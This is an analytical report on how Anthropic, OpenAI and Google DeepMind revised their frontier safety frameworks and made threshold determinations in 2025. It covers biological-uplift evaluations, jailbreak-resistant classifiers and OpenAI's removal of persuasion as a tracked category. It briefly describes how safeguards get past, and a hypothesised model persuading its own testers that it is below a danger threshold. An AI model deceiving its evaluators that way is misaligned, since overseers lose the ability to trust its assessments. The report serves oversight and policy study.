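# Revisions of frontier AI safety frameworks and whether early threshold determinations can serve as stable precedents

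## What are frontier safety frameworks, and why would a threshold decision serve as a precedent?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the model abilities that could cause severe harm and sets out the safeguards required once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

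Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023), which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily and kept the power to rewrite them. Anthropic and OpenAI both call theirs a "living document". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out that the company could always revise its policy, but that readers easily got the impression that it could not ("binding ourselves to the mast").

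### From a threat to a safeguard

Suppose someone with an undergraduate degree in biology wants to make and release a known pathogen but lacks a specialist's practical knowledge. Could an AI model supply that knowledge?

A framework starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from something a model can do to a severe harm. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give threat actors "meaningful uplift" and so increase the expected harm. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it.

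The developer then turns the story into a capability threshold, a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies that METR surveyed use such thresholds. The biological ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as METR set them side by side at the end of 2025, all describe someone like the graduate, and no two of them match:

- Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to deploy them.
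- OpenAI's threshold, which it calls High, was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind's threshold, a Critical Capability Level (CCL) named CBRN uplift level 1, was uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. The comparison is with a world without generative AI.

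These differences can change whether a model meets a threshold. Suppose the model helps the graduate produce a flask of the pathogen but not spread it. On a literal reading, this meets OpenAI's threshold, which covers only creating the threat, but not Anthropic's, which also includes deployment. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much expected harm the flask adds.

Developers then test the model. They can't directly test whether it would enable a catastrophe, so they test parts of the task and infer the overall risk from the results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR lists trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions. Testers also try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

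Google DeepMind adds an early-warning stage by setting an alert threshold below the capability level, so that a model reaches the alert threshold first. Some time can pass between reaching the two. In a passage of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published documents, Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack capabilities but did not provide the uplift that the capability level requires.

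A threshold determination is a developer's formal decision about its own model, because test scores alone do not settle whether the model has crossed a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

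A threshold decision can require stronger protections even when tests don't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in use in spring 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Ordinary protections were enough if tests showed that the model was of little use to the graduate. The model needed stronger protections if tests showed that it plainly enabled the graduate to succeed. It also needed them if the testers couldn't tell, because Anthropic had then not shown that the model was far enough from the thresholds.

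A precautionary determination is a decision to apply the safeguards on that last ground, without finding that the model has reached the threshold. The first decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI were precautionary, which greatly affects what anyone can infer from them.

Some safeguards are meant to stop the graduate from getting help through the ordinary product. Classifiers, for instance, are smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers. Other safeguards are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without classifiers. Anthropic calls its package of such measures ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, the threshold above High, it also requires them during development.

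In the original design, a developer waits if its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's first policy, for example, included a commitment to pause development and deployment in that case, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Deciding whether a model meets the written definition of a threshold can therefore have large consequences.

### Why look back at a decided case

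The three thresholds are vague because they use "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" without a unit of measurement. For example, a model might enable ten more graduates in a thousand to make the pathogen, or it might only help each of them finish a month sooner. None of the thresholds specifies whether either effect would count as significant.

Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that parties may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. The difficulty also arises outside biology. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

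A past decision can help clarify what the definition leaves vague, because it involves a named model, a date, a body of test results and a consequence. Once a company has decided from a model's biology results that it can no longer rule out serious uplift, the phrase "serious biological uplift" has at least one concrete example. The next evaluator then only has to ask whether the new model does as well as the old one on comparable tests, and doesn't need to define "significantly" in general.

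An earlier threshold decision can serve as a reference point or, more strongly, as a precedent. A reference point is only for comparing a new model's capability with the earlier model's. A precedent gives a reason to decide a similar later case the same way, much as an earlier judgment does in court. Unlike a reference point, a precedent applies only if the two cases raise the same question.

Developers already reason from their own past cases. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro additional cyber testing because its predecessor had reached the alert threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026),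 it cited the steps it had taken for biology in June 2025 and wrote that it was "applying the same principle here".

These examples are weaker than they may look. Each company is consulting its own record, not a rival's, and OpenAI applied to hacking only the procedure it had used for biology. Its conclusion about biology could hardly have carried over, since the two thresholds describe different abilities. Still, the examples show that these companies look back at their earlier decisions and that doing so has practical effects.

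Outsiders also need thresholds that do not change whenever a company edits its policy, whether they are legislators drawing a red line or researchers checking if the company has become more lenient. So far, the law has not set any. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the thresholds it refers to are, in the extract METR reproduces, those "used by the large frontier developer". Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are likewise to define their own measurable risk tiers. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it kept its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

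### Versions and determinations in order

The table below lists the published versions of the three frameworks alongside the first determinations of 2025 and some of the main later ones. The version dates come from the changelog to Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's website, and, for OpenAI's second version, the title page of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Framework version | Threshold determination |
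|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first version (Beta) | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution |
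| 17 July 2025 | | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution |
| 1 August 2025 | | Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | |
| 10 February 2026 | | Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross its threshold AI R&D-4 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | |
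| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | |
| 7 August 2026 | | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 10 November 2026 | | Anthropic discloses that it has met its automated-R&D threshold |

As the middle of the table shows, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged their first case under wording they had recently revised. Anthropic's version 2.2 took effect eight days before the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's rewrite came about three months before its decision on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer.

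At Google DeepMind, the order was reversed. Version 2.0 of its framework was in force when Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August. The card reported what The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* describes as a possible crossing of the early-warning threshold, the company's first biological alert. Fifty-two days later, Google DeepMind (2025) released version 3.0 and said it had "sharpened" its definitions of the capability levels.

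The dates alone don't show why a company revised its framework. It may have an honest reason, such as preparing for a more capable model or applying what it learned from using its rules for the first time, but it also has a commercial interest in rules that it can meet. The dates do show which version of a framework applied to each decision, and two of those three versions are no longer in force. Google DeepMind replaced its version within weeks, and Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 with a comprehensive rewrite, which it then revised four more times by July.

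The kind of evidence has also changed. In 2025, each decision concerned a particular model that testers could examine. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's securities filing, that the company based the determination it disclosed in November 2026 on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

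### What survives a change of definition

A threshold determination combines evidence about a model, a threshold in a particular wording, and a standard of proof, which sets whether the company must show that the model has reached the threshold or merely fail to show that it hasn't. The verdict depends on all three. If a revision changes the wording or the standard, the old verdict may no longer hold, but the test results are still evidence about the model.

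Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 50 of 100 biology graduates complete a harmless practice version of the laboratory work when they have the model to help them. With only the tools of 2021, 20 of them complete it. With the other AI models already on the market, 45 do. Measured against 2021, the uplift is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. Measured against the market, it is 50 − 45 = 5. A company that switched from one baseline to the other could move the same model from well above its threshold to well below it without running a single new test. (OpenAI's choice of a fixed year guards against exactly this: the measured assistance does not shrink because rival models have improved.)

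After such a switch, the old result of 50 graduates in 100 is still valid, and a later model that gets 70 through the same exercise is still more capable. The decided case therefore remains a reference point, provided that the test results are on record and someone can repeat the test. But the verdict "This counts as serious uplift" does not automatically carry over, because it was based on a comparison with 2021 tools and the company now compares models with something else.

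A precautionary determination establishes less that could carry over to a revised framework. If the company in the example had been unsure about its 30 points and applied the safeguards anyway, its decision would have established only that the company could not show, with the tests it had at the time, that the model was safely below the threshold. Even under the old wording, it would not have established that 30 points is serious uplift.

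## What did the first threshold determinations of 2025 decide?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against its use for biological weapons. All three companies added the safeguards as a precaution, without finding that their models had reached the capability threshold.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 against its CBRN-3 threshold. It compared the model's help with that of the tools available in 2023, according to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

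Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report on the decision, words the threshold inconsistently. The main text uses "create/obtain and deploy", but a footnote uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Under the footnote's wording, any one of the three is enough, so a model that helped the biology graduate produce a flask of pathogen would meet the threshold even if it could not help spread it.

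Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.2 that it might be unable to show this for a substantial period, even for models "not demonstrably close" to the threshold.

Most of Anthropic's tests were therefore what it calls rule-out evaluations. A low score on such a test shows that a model is below the threshold, but a high score does not show that the model has crossed it. Rule-in evaluations, which can show that, are harder to run and typically need human participants.

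In the main test with human participants, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

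In its threat analysis, Anthropic put the acceptable level at 2.8 times or less and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. On this trial alone, Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

That caution was reasonable, because the trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Each of the two averages had a margin of 13 points either way. Within those margins, the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 times (50% with Opus 4 and 38% without it) to 6.3 times (76% with it and 12% without).

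It also couldn't have shown that a model was dangerous by the 5-times standard. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. (Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative mark. If that means the difference between the groups, it was out of reach too, since the difference could be at most 0.75.)

The other biological tests pointed in different directions:

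| Test | Mark that Anthropic used | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 (design and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen) | Under 50% rules the threshold out; over 80% rules it in | 83%, best of five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
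| Designing DNA orders that escape screening | A fully viable design that evades several screening methods | No complete design |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Only the first virology task produced a score above a rule-in mark, and Anthropic wrote merely that the two virology results raised its level of concern. Two of the other tests were weak evidence because an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already beaten the experts on the image questions, and Anthropic considered the grading of the weapons questions unreliable.

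Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested before.

Anthropic's conclusion followed the evidence closely. The company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could not clearly rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It left open a return to the ordinary protections if further study showed they were enough.

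The May decision did not rest on the test results alone. Anthropic explained in its activation report that, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early.

The safeguards were narrower than the threshold's name suggests, because the new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its secure systems and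 required a second person to approve access. It did not design these security measures to stop states that target the company specifically.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

The High threshold in OpenAI's framework covered helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described the same threshold in two other ways. Its introduction referred to helping a novice "create severe biological harm", and its threat model referred to helping novices acquire or create known threats and deploy them. A model that helped novices create a threat but not deploy it would meet the threshold in the framework but probably not the one in the system card.

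OpenAI listed seven biological evaluations. None of them compared novices who had the model with novices who did not, although the threshold is about novices. Four were sets of questions:

- On long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, ChatGPT agent scored above 20% at every stage. So did o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, when it could browse the web.
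- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier OpenAI models but worse than the median of 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%. OpenAI had once reported 43% for o3 on this test, and lowered the figure after further work to remove contamination, such as answers that the model could have looked up.
- On tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up only by doing the work, it beat a PhD expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but not the experts' consensus (80%).
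- On 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.

The remaining three evaluations relied on expert judgment. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the agent performed at roughly o3's level except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, found no significant uplift in designing new threats.

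Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and for researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and the model made mistakes that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. The evidence of uplift was strongest for people who already knew more than the novice in the definition.

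Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group could conclude that a model lacked High capability if its automated test scores stayed under "indicative thresholds" that OpenAI had set beforehand. In the biology results, OpenAI published experts' scores for comparison but not those thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how close the agent's scores were to them.

In June 2025, OpenAI still placed o3 below High, BGR reported. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts ChatGPT Agent's results on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests at a similar level to o3's. If so, the test results alone don't explain why only the agent got the High safeguards.

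OpenAI argued that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that recent gains, though each looked minor, could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a good reason to act at some point, because a developer that waits for one large jump may never see one. But it doesn't explain why the right point was ChatGPT agent rather than the model before or after it.

OpenAI concluded that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold and said it had chosen "a precautionary approach". Anthropic's policy required it to act in such a case, but OpenAI's framework was looser. It listed three possible outcomes of a review: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or the company should investigate further. The list was open-ended, but it did not include treating a model as High without finding that it was High. The framework did commit OpenAI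 to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross the threshold.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier sent conversations about biology to a second model, which judged whether the user could safely see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time OpenAI's case for releasing a model rested on safeguards and not just the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

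### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

The threshold was CBRN uplift level 1 in its earlier wording, from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). A model reached it if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

Crossing the alert threshold, which was set below the capability level, meant that a model might reach that level before the company next ran its tests.

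In Google's tests, Deep Think beat the company's earlier models on multiple-choice questions. The knowledge these questions cover is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a low score would have been reassuring, but the high score showed little. Deep Think's answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get a user through all the difficult steps.

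The decisive evidence came from 8 internal and 7 external experts, who worked through scenarios of an attack by someone with few resources and estimated how much the model would increase the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely such an attack was to succeed in the first place, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Outside testers, whose results were still provisional, found errors in the model's answers that only an expert would notice, which would limit the model's value to a novice.

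Of the three companies, Google disclosed the least about where it set its threshold. It did not publish the experts' numerical estimates or the result that would have kept the model below the alert threshold, and it withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. People outside the company therefore cannot repeat the assessment from the published record.

Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold and that further study was needed to decide whether it had reached the capability level itself. Since Google could not rule that out, it took "a precautionary approach". It blocked dangerous answers, monitored use in two stages (automated review, then human), suspended abusive accounts and had specialists attack the safeguards. Before launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Security for the model's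 weights already met the framework's recommended level.

Google could still rule out the capability level after a model met the alert threshold. Deep Think also met the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, and Google stated that Deep Think had not reached the capability level in that area, but declined to say the same for biology.

### How firm were the decisions?

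The same companies were quite willing to make definite findings about other thresholds. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, for example, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had "determined" that Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. Set side by side, the decisions look like this:

| Model | Threshold | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | Could not rule it out |
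| Claude Sonnet 4 | CBRN-3 | Below |
| Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-4 (help for state weapons programs) | Below |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI R&D-4 (doing an entry-level researcher's work) | Below |
| ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
| ChatGPT agent | High, cybersecurity | Below |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert for CBRN uplift level 1 | Reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN uplift level 1 | Undecided |
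| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber uplift level 1 | Below |

Every definite finding about a capability threshold in the table is negative. The one definite positive finding concerns an alert threshold.

Public accounts easily lost this distinction. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak added to the confusion by calling the agent the first model that the company had "classified as 'High'" for biological risk, according to *GPT Agent is standing by*. The Decoder wrote that Google's Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas but only "may have reached" the biological alert threshold. Google's position was nearly the reverse, that the model had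 reached the alert threshold but whether it had reached the capability level was undecided.

Whether a developer makes a finding or takes a precaution depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. It can only take a precaution when its results are consistent with uplift either above or below the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's trial had included ten times as many people and produced the same averages. If the 13-point margins reflect chance differences between participants, they would shrink to about 4 points, and the uplift would lie between roughly 2.0 and 3.2 times. That range would exclude the 5-times mark but not the 2.8-times one, even though the model would be the same.

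### What can a precautionary decision settle for later models?

A first determination can settle when a company should apply safeguards. Once a company has applied them on inconclusive evidence, a later model that does at least as well on comparable tests gives it the same reason to do so, unless the company has learned something that lowers the risk. OpenAI followed this reasoning within weeks. In the *GPT-5* system card, it wrote that it was treating the new model as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and that it again had no definitive evidence. In August 2026 it was still "treating" new models as High in biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists classifying a system as High without definitive evidence among the practices that the industry should copy.

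But a precautionary decision can't establish where the threshold lies. Anthropic's decision is consistent with Opus 4 being well short of CBRN-3 or already past it. It would therefore be a mistake to argue that a later model has crossed the threshold because it is more capable than Opus 4, or that a model is safe because it is less capable.

The negative findings are more informative about where the threshold lies, at least on one side. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70 times, was below the threshold, so it did not consider that much uplift on this trial "significant" help. This bound is approximate because the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not say how far above 1.70 the threshold lay. OpenAI's decisions are even less informative, since it placed o3 below High in June and treated ChatGPT agent as High in July based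 on mostly similar scores.

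## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion, and what else did its 2025 rewrite change?

In its first framework, OpenAI treated persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds, as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. It dropped persuasion from version 2, published in April 2025, three months before it applied that version's High threshold to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit the framework, which covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

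### Persuasion in the first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels for each risk. For persuasion, they compared a model's output with human efforts:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content can be |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing (an op-ed from a reputable news source) or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
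| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

OpenAI worried mainly about cost. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, but a model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level for almost nothing. OpenAI compared a model rated Medium for persuasion to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, useful for scams and election campaigns. It said a model rated High could "dramatically affect elections".

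OpenAI used persuasion for the first of its two worked examples, in which a newly trained model scores High. OpenAI's response there is to hold back the release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium, and to protect the model from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation operations.

In version 2, OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies, including its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state laws on labeling the origin of AI-made content. These measures may well be useful, but none is a test that a model must pass before release.

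### Which criteria does persuasion fail?

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and cited its definition of severe harm, but did not discuss each criterion separately.

Suppose a political group uses a model to hold a million private conversations with voters and swings a national election. The criteria would apply roughly as follows:

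1. **Plausible.** OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm. The path to a swung election is easy to describe, and OpenAI described it in the beta. The path from there to thousands of deaths needs another step, such as a war that the winner starts.
2. **Measurable.** Tests must closely track the potential for the severe harm. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot changes people's answers to a survey, but that is a long way from measuring whether it could swing an election.
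3. **Severe.** The harm must reach the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. A swung election doesn't count unless its consequences do. This is the only criterion that OpenAI's explanation points to.
4. **Net new.** The outcome must be out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. Campaigns could already hire canvassers, but not hold a million skilled conversations for next to nothing. Persuasion passes.
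5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it. A campaign works over weeks, and courts or the next election may be able to undo the result. Persuasion probably fails.

The answer is different at the highest level of the old scale, where a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such a model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and that risk seems severe.

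A capability can qualify for tracking under OpenAI's framework even if only its higher levels would be catastrophic. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity because a much more capable model might kill thousands of people, even though one that writes slightly better phishing emails won't. By the same reasoning, it should have judged persuasion by its High and Critical levels. Its reason for dropping persuasion applies to the influence campaigns of 2025 but not to the superhuman persuader in its earlier definition.

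### The argument over the removal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that the only technical reason he could find for excluding persuasion was the fifth criterion. He accepted the purpose of that criterion, since society can cope imperfectly with some harms after they begin. But he argued that persuasion is a special case, because the people who could stop it might be persuaded not to. A model at the Critical level could presumably also convince its testers that it was below that level.

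He agreed that OpenAI could deal with Medium-level persuasion elsewhere. But he argued that a company should start measuring a risk long before it becomes dangerous, and objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for research.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that follows the safety practices of AI companies, took the opposite view. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he wrote that removing persuasion "seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less worried about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

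Part of this disagreement is about what counts as "persuasion". Mowshowitz's most worrying case is an AI that talks its overseers out of stopping it, which is closer to what Stein-Perlman calls manipulation. OpenAI kept some of this in its framework. The beta put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. Version 2 mentions them in two new research areas, with social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards.

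*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, quotes Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, who said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only harm on a very large scale, so it would not capture a danger to one child, however grave.

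An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. The point about ambiguity has some support. Goldman and Kahn also mention research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A high score on a persuasion test could reflect that ability as much as an ability to produce propaganda.

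Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe mainly described the change, though he is sometimes counted among its critics. He said that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its rules on model development and use. That is close to OpenAI's own account. He added that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where the persuasive power of AI is still contested.

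### What became of the old ratings?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, had a different concern. She told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it.

In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories. The persuasion rating was borderline. When OpenAI compared the model's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, the AI material was more persuasive in 3 of 12 cases, but not overall. OpenAI also rated o1, its first reasoning model, Medium for persuasion in December 2024.

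Medium was one level below the point at which OpenAI would have had to add safeguards, so OpenAI dropped the category before any published rating had triggered that requirement. This timing is compatible with Bogen's worry but doesn't prove it.

When OpenAI announced version 2, it listed GPT-4o and o1 among six systems for which it had published findings. It did not withdraw their persuasion ratings or explain how to interpret them from then on. The ratings remain in the old system cards, but OpenAI has since abolished both the persuasion category and the Medium level.

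OpenAI also rated o1 Medium for CBRN. Readers can still compare that rating with OpenAI's later decisions on biology by treating it as roughly "below High". They can't do the same with the persuasion rating, because version 2 has no High threshold for persuasion.

The GPT-4o test results could still be a reference point for newer models, but the rating can't serve as a precedent under version 2, because no decision under that version involves judging how persuasive a model is.

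### The return as "harmful manipulation"

OpenAI returned to the subject of persuasion in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and defines it as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Google DeepMind had already added a manipulation threshold in September 2025.

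The new harmful manipulation category differs from OpenAI's old persuasion category, which measured how persuasive a model's content was, whether or not anyone used it to deceive. An honest and very effective op-ed counted towards the old rating, but it would hardly count as harmful manipulation.

The new category also has no scale. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For manipulation, it writes that "this risk tier" is exploratory and may change substantially, but it doesn't describe a tier. The 2026 text therefore gives testers no benchmark for manipulation, whereas the 2023 levels, though crude, at least let them ask whether a model wrote as persuasively as a newspaper columnist.

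OpenAI's case for not testing models for persuasion has narrowed. The 2026 document sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An influence campaign that set off a deadly riot could meet that bar, so the argument that persuasion isn't dangerous enough to test for is much weaker. OpenAI's remaining argument is that monitoring after release works better than evaluating a model beforehand. It says it is still in the "early stages" of working out how to assess the risk.

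Monitoring lets OpenAI catch a campaign that is under way on its own services. The old category was for finding out before release whether a new model was far more persuasive than the last one, and monitoring can't do that.

### Where the other risks went

Persuasion was the only one of the four original categories that OpenAI removed entirely. It split two of the others:

| In the beta | In version 2 |
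|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked category |
| CBRN: biological and chemical | Tracked category |
| CBRN: nuclear and radiological | Research category |
| Model autonomy: doing AI research | Tracked category, as AI self-improvement |
| Model autonomy: surviving and copying itself | Research category |
| Model autonomy: acting alone over long tasks | Research category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
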